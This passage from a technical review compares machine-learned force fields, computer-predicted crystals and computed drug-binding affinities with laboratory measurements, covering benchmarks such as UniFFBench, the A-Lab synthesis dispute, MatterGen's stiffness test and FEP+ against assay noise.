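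Shinagawa and colleagues, most of whom work for the Japanese company Preferred Networks, changed the functional instead. They trained their commercial model, PFP v8, on 3 million calculations with the more accurate functional r2SCAN and on a much larger set of older data. Users can choose which functional the model imitates. The researchers compared its predictions with measured formation energies for 1,100 crystals. The average error was 162 meV per atom when the model imitated PBE and 80 meV when it imitated r2SCAN, the same as for actual r2SCAN calculations. The model apparently lost almost no accuracy in imitating DFT, and most of the remaining error seems to come from the functional.

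Melting points are a harder test, because calculating them takes simulations too long for ordinary DFT. Shinagawa and colleagues simulated solid and liquid side by side and looked for the temperature at which neither grew. Across 13 materials, changing from PBE to r2SCAN cut the average error from 279 to 133 kelvin, with the largest improvements for salt and the oxides.

Gold and platinum each show mainly one of the two kinds of error. Gold melts at 1,338 kelvin, but the model predicted about 830 with either functional. An earlier force field fitted to PBE had predicted 972 kelvin, so more than two-thirds of the error probably came from PBE and the rest from an imperfect fit to it. For platinum, the model predicted about 1,570 kelvin instead of 2,045. Earlier DFT calculations had reproduced the measured value, so this error came from the network. A user could not have identified these causes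 from the wrong melting points alone.

How researchers assemble training data can add further errors. In the widely used Materials Project data, calculations for eight metals, including iron and nickel, contain an extra correction called Hubbard U, but only when oxygen or fluorine is present. The network then has to fit two incompatible sets of energies for the same metal, with an artificial transition between them. Omissions from the data can also cause errors. Hänseroth and Dreßler found that their model underestimated the density of molten alkali chlorides by 11 to 18%, which they attribute partly to training data that left out the weak long-range attraction between atoms.

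### Fifteen hundred minerals

The broadest comparison with measurements is by Mannan, Bihani and colleagues (2025), in *UniFFBench*, who collected about 1,500 minerals containing 85 elements. The collection has four parts:

- 1,343 minerals with measured structures, mostly under ordinary conditions
- 75 chosen to cover a wide range of temperatures and pressures
- 50 in which different elements share the same positions in the crystal
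- 100 with measured elastic constants, which describe how strongly a crystal resists stretching and shearing

Some of these minerals contain up to 23 elements, but no structure in MPtrj, a common training set of about 1.5 million structures, has more than nine.

Mannan and colleagues started each simulation from the measured structure, at the measured temperature and pressure where these were known. They let the crystal settle for 50 picoseconds, then ran the simulation for another 50. They counted a simulation as failed if it broke down before the end or if the density or crystal dimensions were off by more than 100%. They tested six models in full and later added UMA and MACE-OMAT, which were trained on much larger datasets.

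| Model | Simulations completed | Average density error | Average error in elastic constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHGNet, M3GNet | Under 15% | Over 10% | Almost no usable results |
| MACE, SevenNet | About 75% to 95% | About 10% or less | 20–25% for stretching, higher for shear |
| MatterSim | 100% | About 10% or less | 20–25% for stretching, higher for shear |
| Orb | 100% | About 10% or less | Over 80% |
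| MACE-OMAT | 100% | 6.9% | 20–45% |
| UMA | 100% | 5.3% | 20–45% |

The density figures cover only the simulations that succeeded, so they make the models that often failed look better than they are. CHGNet and M3GNet failed because their forces could change wildly from one step to the next when atoms came close together. This happened because the curvature of their energy in that region was 100 to 1,000 times that of a smooth textbook formula. Small errors in energy and force at the start of a run did not reliably indicate that it would stay stable, so a user would have had little warning.

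Mannan and colleagues consider a density error of 2 to 3% acceptable in practice, and no model met that standard. It is a strict standard for models trained on DFT, because DFT itself was off by 2.5% on average in a comparison of ten minerals. The learned models were off by 5.2%, so roughly half of their density error would have remained even if they had reproduced DFT perfectly.

The elastic errors came mostly from the networks. For calcite, DFT missed the measured shear modulus, which describes resistance to shearing, by 2%, while the models missed it by 189%. For lead, the models' error was −537%, which means they predicted a negative shear modulus, and a real crystal with one would collapse. Elastic constants depend on how the forces change as the crystal deforms, and a network can get the forces roughly right but their rate of change badly wrong. The version of Orb in this test also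 predicted forces directly instead of deriving them from an energy, so its forces were not guaranteed to be consistent with any energy. It kept every crystal intact but had the least accurate elastic constants of the models that ran reliably.

#### Rankings on computational benchmarks

Developers usually rank these models on Matbench Discovery, which tests how well they identify the stable crystals among about 250,000 hypothetical ones. The model adjusts each candidate's structure until the energy stops falling, then predicts the crystal's formation energy and how far it is from being stable (*DPA4*, 2026). The benchmark compares these predictions with DFT calculations. Mannan and colleagues found little correlation between a model's accuracy for formation energies on this benchmark and its accuracy for measured densities, crystal dimensions or elastic constants. They had only a handful of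 models to compare, so this result is weak evidence by itself.

Gawkowski and colleagues reached a partly different conclusion with 15 models, including several newer ones. They compared each model's simulations with DFT simulations of the same materials. Models that scored better on Matbench Discovery also reproduced the arrangement and vibrations of the atoms better. Errors in pressure, however, showed little relation to a model's benchmark score.

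The two studies can be reconciled because Gawkowski and colleagues held the size of the simulated box fixed, while UniFFBench let it change. If a model gets the pressure wrong in a fixed box, the crystal will swell or shrink once the box can change, and the density will be wrong. So a good score on the benchmark probably means that a model imitates DFT well in most respects, but density is one of the exceptions. Gawkowski and colleagues suspect that the error again comes from the training data, because the DFT settings used to produce them were precise enough for energies and forces but too coarse for pressure.

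### Error bars from a few hundred measurements

A model trained on DFT learns DFT's errors too, but it could also estimate how large they are. Kellner, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Errors that matter*, built a set of models called PET-UAFD to do this. They trained five networks, each on a different version of DFT: PBE, two variants of PBE, r2SCAN, and r2SCAN with a term for weak long-range attraction. Where the five disagree, at least some must be wrong, so the amount of disagreement gives a rough indication of the likely error.

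Disagreement alone is not an error bar, since five functionals can differ by more or less than they differ from reality. Kellner and colleagues therefore calibrated it on measurements. They combined the five predictions as

V = w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ + w₃V₃ + w₄V₄ + w₅V₅,

with weights that add up to 1. Instead of looking for one best set of weights, they fitted a whole distribution of weights, choosing its centre and width to make the measured values as probable as possible. The centre gives the best prediction. For the error bar, they repeat a simulation with four other sets of weights, each shifted along a different direction of the distribution, and combine the differences:

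σ² = (z₁ − z₀)² + (z₂ − z₀)² + (z₃ − z₀)² + (z₄ − z₀)²,

where z₀ is the density, say, from the central weights and z₁ to z₄ are the densities from the shifted ones.

The calibration needed few measurements. Kellner and colleagues used the energies needed to split 222 molecules into atoms and three properties of 44 solids: the energy needed to separate the atoms, the spacing between them and the resistance to compression. That makes at most 354 values, some of which they removed as outliers. These were enough because the networks had already learned the chemistry from DFT, so the measurements only had to fix four independent weights and ten numbers describing their spread.

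They then tested the calibrated ensemble on 21 liquids, mostly molten metals but also water and molten salt. The calibration had included no liquids, so this was validation in the strict sense. Arsenic was excluded from the density comparison because the liquid broke apart in simulations with three of the five networks. For the others, the average density error was 0.30 grams per cubic centimetre, compared with 0.41 for PBE. The best single network also had an error of 0.30, so calibration gave the predictions error bars but did not make them more accurate than that network's.

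Those error bars grew and shrank with the actual density errors, which ranged from very small to more than 10%. They also tracked errors in the liquids' structure, described by how often pairs of atoms lie at each distance from one another. The predicted uncertainty was small for sodium and nickel, where the simulation matched experiment well, and large for manganese and chromium, where it did not. In molten gallium, the networks' predictions differed mainly in the proportions of two local arrangements of atoms, and the measured curve passed through the points where the predicted curves crossed.

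The error bars were sometimes too narrow. When Kellner and colleagues held back a fifth of the calibration data at a time, the predicted and actual errors agreed well for three of the four properties. For the fourth, the energy needed to pull a solid apart, the smallest predicted errors were only about half the actual ones. The simulated structures of molten salt, scandium and vanadium also differed from the measurements by more than the error bars. Kellner and colleagues attribute these differences to faults in the experiments. They may be right, since earlier papers had also questioned those data, but they needed this explanation only where the model's results disagreed with the measurements.

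PET-UAFD also cannot detect an error that all five functionals share. Because the weights add up to 1, any combination of five identical predictions is the same prediction, and the error bar is zero even if that prediction is wrong. Kellner and colleagues had to choose functionals for which large training sets already existed, so the five are fairly similar. They also removed cases that the networks could not handle at all, such as solid noble gases, which fell apart in simulation because the networks did not account for atoms more than 4.5 ångströms away.

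The simplest version of the method runs five simulations that each use five networks, which takes 25 times the usual computation. PET-EXP, a version that needs less computation, uses one network with five small output sections and runs a single simulation with the central weights. It then calculates how the average would have changed if the simulation had used each of the other sets of weights. For molten gallium, this gave almost the same error bars as the full method, with virtually no extra computation.

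Such an error bar may be more useful than a modest gain in accuracy to anyone hoping to skip an experiment. An engineer could accept the simulated density of molten nickel but measure that of manganese in the laboratory. The engineer would need to know how often the true value falls outside the error bars, however, and twenty liquids are too few to establish that.

### Battery materials and single layers

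Most training structures are crystals with atoms at or near rest, so a model may do worse when an atom is halfway between two resting places. Ions in a battery have to cross an energy barrier to move between such places. In *Evaluation of Foundational Machine Learned Interatomic Potentials for Migration Barrier Predictions*, Bheemaguli, Xiao and Sai Gautam (2025) tested five models on 574 of these migration paths. The reference values were DFT calculations, so the test measures only the error the models add to DFT's own.

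The best model, MACE-MP-0, was off by 0.31 electronvolts on average. At room temperature, an error that large changes the predicted speed of the ions by a factor of more than 100,000. A few very bad predictions raise this average, but even without its 37 worst cases, Orb-v3 had an average error of 0.20 electronvolts, or a factor of about 2,000 in speed. These errors are too large for the predictions to replace measurements.

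The models are still good enough for screening. Orb-v3 correctly classified 85% of the paths as having barriers above or below 0.5 electronvolts; those below could make good conductors. Always guessing "poor conductor" would have been right about 57% of the time. The models' paths were usually a better starting point for a DFT calculation than a straight line between the two resting places, so they could save computing time even when their barriers were wrong.

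Sheets one or a few atoms thick also differ from the training data, which is mostly three-dimensional. *Are universal machine learning interatomic potentials (uMLIPs) a real alternative* (Maździarz, 2026) compared seven learned models with the best classical force fields on 19 such structures of molybdenum disulfide, silicon, germanium and tin, again using DFT as the reference. Typical errors were 3 to 14% for structure and 25 to 75% for mechanical properties. Only MACE and MatterSim never gave a physically impossible result. The others sometimes broke the rule that a material's properties must have the same symmetry as its crystal, for example by making a sheet stiffer in one direction than in another that should be equivalent.

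Maździarz's conclusion that classical force fields are still the best option goes further than the results support. Three of the seven learned models had a lower total error than the classical force fields, even though those were the best available for each material. Some of the symmetry violations were also tiny, such as a stiffness of 65.9 in one direction and 66.1 in the other. The argument about computing time is also out of date. On a single processor core, the learned models took about 1,000 to 65,000 times as long as the simplest classical formula for silicon. But the smallest version of DPA4C, the model family behind the 2-billion-atom simulations, runs about twice as fast on a graphics processor as a well-known classical force field for metals.

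Learned force fields can be inaccurate even for pure elements. In *Benchmarking Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials on Elemental Systems*, Tahmasbi, Knüpfer and colleagues (2025) found that MatterSim and MACE-OMAT predicted the volumes of transition metals well. For alkali metals such as sodium, both did worse than a model they had trained on only about 24,000 structures of pure elements. A very large training set can still cover some materials poorly, and users can't tell which ones from its size.

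### The leading models in late 2026

Hänseroth and Dreßler report that DPA-4.1-MAX-OAM-PFT led the Matbench Discovery benchmark in November 2026, with an F1 score of 0.935. The F1 score combines the share of crystals labelled stable that really are stable with the share of stable crystals that the model finds, and a perfect score is 1. About three years earlier, the best score was 0.57. The leading model has 99 million parameters, and PET-OAM-XL, another top model, has more than seven times as many.

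These scores measure agreement with DFT. In a test by Gawkowski and colleagues, PET-OAM-XL also reproduced the arrangement of atoms better than the other 14 models, but the reference was again DFT. That test did not include the DPA leader, and Mannan and colleagues included neither model in their comparison with measured minerals.

Some lower-ranked models have been tested against measurements. One of Hänseroth and Dreßler's mid-sized models predicted the melting points of seven metals and salts with an average error of 58 kelvin. *SLUSCHI-UP* (2026) tested an earlier DPA model on ten materials, including some that melt at very high temperatures. A correction meant to remove PBE's known errors moved several of the predictions further from experiment and raised the average error to 234 kelvin. Because the two tests used different materials, their averages do not show which model is better,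 and a single figure reported by a developer depends heavily on the choice of materials.

Testing the leading models would require no new laboratory work, because Mannan and colleagues have published their set of minerals, the measured values and the code. A full test of one model takes roughly 1,500 short simulations.

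## Predicted crystals and the attempts to make them

Mannan and colleagues tested learned force fields on existing minerals, which a simulation only has to describe correctly. For a crystal that nobody has seen, chemists also need to know whether the atoms would stay in the predicted arrangement and how to make the crystal. Since 2023, several groups have tried to make computer-predicted crystals.

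### How a computer judges stability

A crystal can release energy when it forms from its elements and still be unstable, because the same atoms might have less energy as a mixture of other compounds. Databases therefore rate each crystal by its energy above the convex hull.

Suppose two elements, A and B, form a compound AB with a formation energy of −400 meV per atom, counting the pure elements as zero. For a proposed compound A₃B, DFT gives −150 meV per atom, or −600 meV for its four atoms. Those four atoms could instead form one unit of AB and two atoms of pure A, with a total of −800 meV. This is 200 meV lower, or 50 meV per atom, so A₃B is 50 meV per atom above the hull.

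On a graph of formation energy against composition, the hull looks like a string pulled tight beneath all the points. A crystal's energy above the hull is

E(x) − H(x),

where x is the share of B atoms, E is the crystal's formation energy and H is the height of the string at that composition. A crystal on the hull counts as stable, but only against the competitors in the database. If A₃B had a formation energy of −250 meV per atom, it would be on the hull in this example. If somebody then found A₂B at −360 meV per atom, A₃B could split into A₂B and pure A. It would now be 20 meV above the hull, although its own energy had not changed.

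These energies apply at absolute zero, but furnaces often run at 1,000 °C or more. When two metals share a set of positions at random and in equal numbers, the mixing lowers the free energy by kT ln 2 per position, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At 1,000 °C this is about 76 meV. If half the atoms in a crystal are in such positions, disorder lowers the free energy by 38 meV per atom, which is more than the margin by which many predicted crystals count as stable. A predicted crystal with each metal in its own set of positions may therefore be less stable than a disordered version, and the large databases contain only ordered crystals.

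A material can also exist without being on the hull. Diamond has more energy than graphite at ordinary pressure, but it lasts because its atoms cannot easily rearrange. *A Synthesizability-Guided Pipeline for Materials Discovery* (Prein, O'Leary and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Materials Project database listed 21 forms of silicon dioxide within 10 meV of the hull, but that cristobalite, a common form, was not among them.

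### GNoME's 380,000 stable crystals

*Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023) describes GNoME, a Google DeepMind project that greatly increased the number of predicted crystals. The team generated many of the candidates by swapping elements in known crystals. They used a neural network to estimate the candidates' energies, checked the most promising ones with DFT, and added the results to the training data. After six rounds, DFT confirmed more than 80% of the candidates selected with the network, compared with under 6% at the start.

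The project produced 2.2 million structures that were stable relative to earlier databases. Many of them competed with one another, and 381,000 remained on the hull once it included them all. Only about 48,000 stable crystals had been known before. The new structures also pushed off the hull at least 5,000 materials previously thought to be stable, as A₂B did to A₃B.

The 80% measures agreement with DFT. For experimental evidence, Merchant and colleagues report that 736 of the structures matched crystals that other researchers had made independently. These matches show that some of the predictions were right, but they don't give a success rate, because nobody had tried to make most of the others. The group also recalculated some of the energies with r2SCAN, a more accurate functional. About 84% of the crystals with two or three elements remained stable, so roughly one in six depended on the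 choice of functional.

In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, two experienced materials chemists, Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), found "scant evidence" of compounds that were new, credible and useful. About 41,700 of the entries, or 11%, contain radioactive elements such as actinium and plutonium, which makes most of them impractical. Many others depend on an unlikely ordering of similar atoms. In TbSmSeO₂, for example, terbium and samarium occupy separate positions, although their ions have the same charge and almost the same size. In a furnace the two would almost certainly mix, and the crystal would then have the same structure as a known lanthanum compound.

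Cheetham and Seshadri also picked ten entries at random and found a known compound with a closely related structure for each. The sample is small, but it suggests that most of the entries have structures closely related to those of known compounds. A new mix of elements in a known structure can be useful, but it is a much smaller achievement than the tenfold expansion in known stable materials that DeepMind announced.

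### The A-Lab dispute

The A-Lab, an automated laboratory in Berkeley, tried to make predicted compounds without human help. Its robots mixed powders, heated them and measured the products by X-ray diffraction. The angles at which a crystal strongly scatters X-rays depend on the spacing of its atoms, so software can compare the measured pattern with the one expected from the prediction. All the targets were on the hull or within 10 meV per atom of it. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) originally reported that the A-Lab had made 41 novel compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days.

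Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) went through the diffraction patterns in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* and concluded that none of the compounds was new. They found at least one of four faults in 35 of the 36 samples that the A-Lab group had classed as full successes:

- In 24, the target was an ordered version of a known disordered compound, and nothing in the data showed that the atoms were ordered.
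- In 18, the calculated pattern fitted the measured one so badly that it proved nothing.
- In 8, the group had fitted the data with a different structure from the one predicted, usually a disordered one.
- In 3, the identification was correct, but somebody had already reported the compound.

For Mg₃NiO₄, the predicted ordering of magnesium and nickel would produce an extra diffraction peak at about 21°. The measured pattern has no such peak and matches a disordered mixture of magnesium and nickel oxides that chemists have studied for years. Five other targets were lead antimony oxides, which Leeman and colleagues think were disordered compounds first reported in the 1980s.

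Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues in the A-Lab group conceded the point about novelty in their *Author Correction*, writing that they had meant the materials were new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". They also reanalysed the patterns by hand. They confirmed 36 of the reported successes, judged four inconclusive and removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake. The corrected result is 36 of 57 targets, or 63%.

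That figure counts a partly disordered version of a target as a success. This rule is reasonable for testing whether robots can make a powder of a given composition, but too lenient for testing the simulation, which had predicted a particular ordered crystal. Leeman and colleagues worked from patterns digitised from published figures, so some of their alternative identifications may be wrong. Even so, neither side now says that the A-Lab discovered dozens of new materials. Szymanski and colleagues also found no clear relationship between a target's calculated stability and whether the A-Lab made it.

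### MatterGen's designed and measured stiffness

Microsoft's MatterGen designs crystals by starting from a random arrangement of atoms and refining their types, their positions and the repeating unit step by step until they form a plausible crystal. Users can steer it towards a property such as magnetism or stiffness. *A generative model for inorganic materials design* (Zeni, Pinsler and colleagues, 2025) counts a crystal as stable if it is within 100 meV per atom of the hull. About 75% of MatterGen's crystals met that standard, but only 3% were below the hull calculated from all known competitors.

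For a laboratory test, the researchers asked for crystals with a bulk modulus of 200 gigapascals (GPa). The bulk modulus measures how strongly a material resists being squeezed from all sides. They tried to make four candidates and succeeded with one, the tantalum chromium oxide TaCr₂O₆.

| Material | Bulk modulus (GPa) | Difference from target |
|---|---|---|
| Designed crystal, calculated by DFT | 222 | +11.0% |
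| Sample made in the laboratory, measured | 169 | −15.5% |
| Related compound known since 1971 | 181 | −9.5% |

The measured value was 24% below the 222 GPa that the simulation had predicted. Zeni and colleagues correctly describe it as within 20% of the target, which is a smaller gap because the target happened to lie between the measured and predicted values.

The sample was also not the crystal that MatterGen had designed, because its tantalum and chromium atoms were disordered. Juelsholt (2026), in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, argues that it was essentially a known compound, TaCrO₄, which was in MatterGen's training data. Zeni and colleagues had fitted their diffraction pattern as if the atoms did not vibrate, which distorts the estimated proportions of the metals. Assuming realistic vibrations, Juelsholt found that the metal atoms were 43% tantalum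 and 57% chromium, instead of the intended one-third and two-thirds. He also estimated that 10% of the sample was chromium oxide, compared with the original estimate of 2%. He acknowledges that his estimate of the composition could be wrong, because nobody has published the details of the instrument.

It is therefore impossible to tell how much of the gap between 222 and 169 GPa comes from DFT and how much from disorder, composition or impurities. The compound from 1971 would have come closer to the 200 GPa target. One sample is weak evidence about MatterGen's designs in general, but no other sample from this project has been measured against its target.

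### Predicting what can be made

Prein and colleagues tried to predict directly which crystals a laboratory could make. They trained one neural network on the chemical formulas in the Materials Project and another on the crystal structures, using about 49,000 compositions that chemists had made and 129,000 with no recorded synthesis. They ranked candidates by the average of the two networks' rankings. In a test on data kept out of training, 76% of the compositions that the combined model classed as makeable had been made, compared with 53% for a simple rule that accepted anything within 50 meV of the hull. Both methods found about 80% of the compositions that chemists had made.

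The model reduced 4.4 million predicted structures to about 500 promising oxides, and the researchers chose 24 to make in the laboratory. Other models, trained on published recipes, suggested the ingredients and temperatures. Eight of the samples stuck to their crucibles and could not be analysed. Seven of the other 16 contained the target oxide, a success rate of 44% for the samples analysed and 29% for all 24 attempted. The experiments took three days.

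Most of the seven were already known, although the Materials Project had labelled them theoretical. The only wholly new structure, a form of Y₂MnFeO₆, made up 3.3% of its sample. The method carries this risk because a network trained on what chemists have made will favour similar crystals, including some that the database doesn't record as made. *Synthesizability Prediction of Crystalline Structures with Structure-Aware Feature Learning and Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) reports that a second model, SyntheFormer, gave high scores to two compounds that other groups went on to make in 2025. Two successes picked out afterwards are weak evidence, because they leave out the high-scoring compounds that nobody has managed to make.

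#### Thirty-four attempts in Florida

*Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues, University of Florida, November 2026) reports a stricter test of 34 three-element compounds listed on or near the hull in public databases. The researchers melted the elements together with an electric arc, then heated some of the samples at 1,000 °C for a week.

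Only eight targets formed an ordered crystal of the right composition. Six of these had a predicted stable structure, and the other two had a different structure with slightly higher energy. Three of the eight (GdPt₂Ge, TiPt₅Si and ZrPt₅Si) were new compounds. Ten more targets formed disordered versions of the predicted structure, and eleven separated into several other substances. The rest formed a different disordered mixture or gave patterns that nobody could identify.

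Stability predictions often differed between databases. Of the 31 targets that appeared in more than one database, 14 were below the hull in one and above it in another. For two compounds of titanium and platinum, the values from two databases differed by about 100 meV per atom, so at least one value for each compound had to be wrong.

Di Gianluca and colleagues then looked for features that could have predicted which targets formed. Another group's neural network had estimated, from the formula alone, how likely each compound was to be disordered. None of the 14 targets with a probability above 50% formed. The researchers also used MatterSim, one of the learned force fields, to check whether each predicted crystal would vibrate stably or shift into another shape. Eleven targets had a low probability of disorder, were below the hull in one of the databases and passed the vibration test. Eight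 of those formed, and none of the other 23 did. The researchers combined these criteria after seeing the results, so the criteria still need testing on new compounds, but applying them takes almost no extra computation.

Calculated stability is a much better guide when the margin is large. In earlier work that the Florida group discusses, Gautier and colleagues made 15 of 16 predicted compounds from one well-understood chemical family. The six that formed as pure samples were all at least 130 meV per atom below the hull, about five times the typical margin of the Florida group's successes. By contrast, Narayan and colleagues tried to make 15 predicted sulfides and selenides, and none formed.

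#### Frameworks that harvest water

Zhiling Zheng's team at Washington University in St. Louis works on metal–organic frameworks, porous crystals in which organic molecules called linkers join metal atoms. To start from chemistry that people already know how to do, the team trained language models on about 4,000 linker changes from the literature. Shaffer (2026), in *Some assembly required, with machine learning*, reports that design agents used simulations to find ten frameworks that harvest water from air better than the leading aluminium-based materials.

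The ten are apparently a series of frameworks that Zheng had already helped to make and measure before he joined the university. In *Shaping the Water-Harvesting Behavior of Metal−Organic Frameworks*, Zheng, Alawadhi and colleagues describe how a language model proposed new linkers by altering existing ones. Ten working frameworks would be a good laboratory result, but Shaffer does not give the number of attempts, so the success rate can't be compared with Florida's 8 of 34. The project also varied a type of framework that chemists could already make, which is easier than finding a way to make an unfamiliar crystal.

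### Synthesis is the weakest step

Simulation predicts synthesis less well than it predicts stability or performance. A program can calculate a crystal's energy or stiffness, and chemists can measure the error, but no general program can calculate what a given set of powders and heating schedule will produce. *Generative Models for Crystalline Materials* (2025), a review, attributes this to the lack of a theory of synthesizability. A model that designs crystals therefore cannot require them to be easy to make, and researchers have to check for this afterwards.

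Errors in predicted stability may have caused more of the failures in Florida, where arc melting left little choice of recipe. But chemists know that the stability calculations leave out temperature and disorder. They can include both, and already do for some alloys, although doing so for every combination of elements would still take too much computing power.

The A-Lab's success depended heavily on the recipe. Its robots tried 353 recipes, and only 30% produced their target. Szymanski and colleagues attribute 11 of the 17 clear failures to slow reactions. They made two of the failed targets by regrinding the powders and heating them to a higher temperature, although one was the disputed Mg₃NiO₄.

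Energies calculated with DFT did help with some recipes. When the A-Lab first tried to make CaFe₂P₂O₉, the ingredients turned into two other phosphates, and only 8 meV per atom was left to drive the final step. The software then switched to a route through a different intermediate, which left 77 meV per atom, and the yield rose by about 70%. But the robots still had to run the reactions to reveal which intermediates would form.

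## Computed drug binding and laboratory assays

Drug chemists can usually make the molecules they design, but each one takes time and money, so they want to know in advance which are worth making. Most small-molecule drugs work by attaching to a protein and changing what it does. Binding affinity is how tightly the drug and the protein hold together, and chemists measure it with laboratory tests called assays.

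One common measure is the dissociation constant, the concentration of free drug at which half of the protein molecules have a drug molecule attached. Another is the IC50, the concentration that halves the protein's activity. Lower numbers mean a more potent drug.

### Free energy perturbation

A drug can stay on its protein for minutes or hours, far too long to simulate atom by atom. Free energy perturbation (FEP) avoids this problem by comparing two similar molecules. Suppose molecule A binds well, and a chemist wants to know whether replacing one of its hydrogen atoms with chlorine, to give molecule B, would improve binding. The program gradually turns A into B, once in the protein's binding site and once in water. No real molecule could change this way, but the method works because a free energy difference depends only on the start and end states.

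A number called λ controls the change. In the simplest version, the energy of the simulated atoms is

U(λ) = (1 − λ)U_A + λU_B,

so they behave like A when λ is 0 and like B when it is 1. The program runs a separate simulation at each of a series of λ values, called windows, and calculates the free energy needed to reach the next one:

ΔG = −kT ln ⟨exp(−ΔU/kT)⟩.

Here ΔU is how much the energy of an arrangement of atoms would change if λ moved to the next value, and the angle brackets mean an average over all the arrangements in the simulation. The steps in λ have to be small because the average is reliable only if the simulation at the current value also produces arrangements that are likely at the next value.

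Adding up the steps gives one total for the protein and one for water, and the difference between these totals is the difference in binding free energy between the two molecules. If turning A into B takes 3.0 kcal/mol in water but 1.6 in the protein, B binds more tightly by 1.4 kcal/mol, which is about a tenfold difference in affinity.

In *The maximal and current accuracy of rigorous protein-ligand binding free energy calculations* (2023), Ross, Lu and colleagues used 12 windows for most changes to a molecule and 24 for changes that alter its electric charge. They normally simulated each window for 20 nanoseconds. Twelve windows in the protein therefore total 240 nanoseconds of simulated time, or 60 million steps of 4 femtoseconds. The forces come from a classical force field, and any errors in it carry over to the result.

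### The limit set by the assays

Ross and colleagues tested FEP+, an FEP program sold by their employer, Schrödinger. Before judging its accuracy, they checked how well laboratories agree with one another. They collected cases in which two different assays had measured the same series of molecules on the same protein, and compared the two assays' results for the differences in binding energy between molecules. They then ran FEP+ on 1,237 molecules with known affinities.

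| | Two assays compared | FEP+ compared with an assay |
|---|---|---|
| Typical disagreement (root mean square) | 0.91 kcal/mol | 1.25 kcal/mol |
| Differences that agree within 1 kcal/mol | 83.0% | 57.5% |
| Differences more than 2 kcal/mol apart | 2.1% | 12.9% |
| Pairs of molecules in the same order | About 86% | About 76% |

Repeating a single assay changes the result much less, by about 0.23 kcal/mol. Most of the disagreement therefore comes from differences between assays, some of them mundane. In one case, a compound stuck to glass containers but not plastic ones, which distorted its measured affinity.

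Ross and colleagues treat the disagreement between assays as a lower limit on the error of any prediction method. The true limit is probably lower, because the 0.91 kcal/mol disagreement includes errors from both assays, while a prediction is compared with only one. If the two assays are equally noisy and their errors are independent, a perfect calculation would differ from either by about 0.64 kcal/mol. FEP+'s own error would then be about 1.07 kcal/mol, which leaves more room for improvement than the table suggests.

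The test was also retrospective, meaning the answers were already known. The researchers prepared each protein and molecule carefully. For a cancer target called TNKS2, they cut the error from 2.10 to 1.60 kcal/mol by including a second form of some molecules, with an extra hydrogen ion. A team working to a deadline might miss that step. Ross and colleagues say that errors are typically higher in prospective use, when the prediction is made before the experiment.

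Chance also affects the result, because each simulation covers only some of the possible arrangements of atoms. *Rapid, accurate, precise and reproducible ligand–protein binding free energy prediction* (2020) reports that 30 independent FEP+ runs varied by up to 3.9 kcal/mol. The researchers have an interest in this finding because they develop a rival method that averages many runs, but others can check it by repeating the calculation.

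AI agents can now submit these calculations, which makes poor settings easier to overlook. The agent in *El Agente Fármaco* (2026) runs its free energy simulations for 10 picoseconds by default, a two-thousandth of the time Ross and colleagues gave each window. Users can lengthen the runs that compare two molecules, but the designers fixed the length of runs that calculate a single molecule's affinity to limit computing time. The program returns a binding energy even though a protein can hardly rearrange itself in 10 picoseconds.

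### Ten candidates in a queue

Suppose a team has designed ten molecules whose true binding energies are spaced 0.3 kcal/mol apart. The team calculates each energy with FEP, then makes the molecules in order, starting with the most negative result.

| Molecule | True energy (kcal/mol) | Calculated energy (kcal/mol) | Place in the queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −10.0 | −8.9 | 4 |
| B | −9.7 | −10.1 | 2 |
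| C | −9.4 | −8.8 | 5 |
| D | −9.1 | −10.3 | 1 |
| E | −8.8 | −8.5 | 7 |
| F | −8.5 | −9.3 | 3 |
| G | −8.2 | −7.1 | 9 |
| H | −7.9 | −8.6 | 6 |
| I | −7.6 | −6.8 | 10 |
| J | −7.3 | −8.1 | 8 |

The errors in this invented example are about average for FEP+. The calculated differences between molecules are typically off by 1.24 kcal/mol, and 34 of the 45 pairs are in the right order. If the team makes only three molecules, it misses A, the best one, but if it makes five, it gets the best four. The calculation is therefore useful for screening, but a team that chose D from the calculation alone would have a molecule that binds 4.6 times less tightly than A.

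The result also depends on how similar the candidates are. If their true energies were only 0.15 kcal/mol apart, the same errors would put A eighth. This matters because drug companies typically use FEP in lead optimisation, according to *Assessing the effect of forcefield parameter sets*. At that stage, chemists make hundreds of variants of a promising molecule, many of which bind about equally well.

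### Predicting affinity without simulating motion

Boltz-2, a free model from MIT and the drug company Recursion, predicts affinity with a neural network. Passaro, Corso and colleagues (2025), in *Boltz-2*, describe a process with three main stages:

1. The network reads the protein's amino acid sequence, related sequences and the drug's chemical structure. It builds a numerical description of how each part relates to every other part.
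2. Starting from random positions, it moves the atoms step by step into a plausible structure of the drug attached to the protein.
3. A separate module uses the description and the structure to estimate the probability that the molecule binds and how strongly, on a scale similar to IC50.

The affinity module was trained on about 1.2 million measured values for 600,000 compounds and on many yes-or-no results. Training gave more weight to differences between molecules in the same assay than to absolute values, because a laboratory's systematic errors largely cancel out in such comparisons.

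On four proteins often used to test FEP, the predictions had an average correlation of 0.66 with measured affinities. Passaro and colleagues say this approaches the accuracy of FEP with at least 1,000 times less computation. But on eight of Recursion's private assays, the correlation was above 0.55 for only three.

Passaro and colleagues removed proteins from the affinity training data if their sequences were at least 90% identical to that of a protein in the FEP test. According to an open review on PREreview, the split between training and test data was not principled enough to rule out leakage. A model can do well on a new protein if its training data include similar molecules tested on a related protein.

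Pandit, Koodli and colleagues (2026), in *STORM*, tested how accurate predictions based on such similarity can be. Their model combines 15 small networks and uses no information about three-dimensional structure. The networks use lists of chemical fragments, and most also use database labels for the protein. The model trains in under half an hour on one graphics processor. On three benchmarks, including the four FEP proteins, its accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of Boltz-2. On a fourth, made up of assays newly added to a public database, STORM had a correlation of 0.355 and Boltz-2 had 0.303. STORM takes 18 microseconds per prediction, and Boltz-2 takes about 45 seconds.

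This shows that a model can get these scores without using structure, though it doesn't prove that Boltz-2 ignores structure. The fourth benchmark is the largest, with 449 assays, and both models did much worse on it than on the four familiar proteins.

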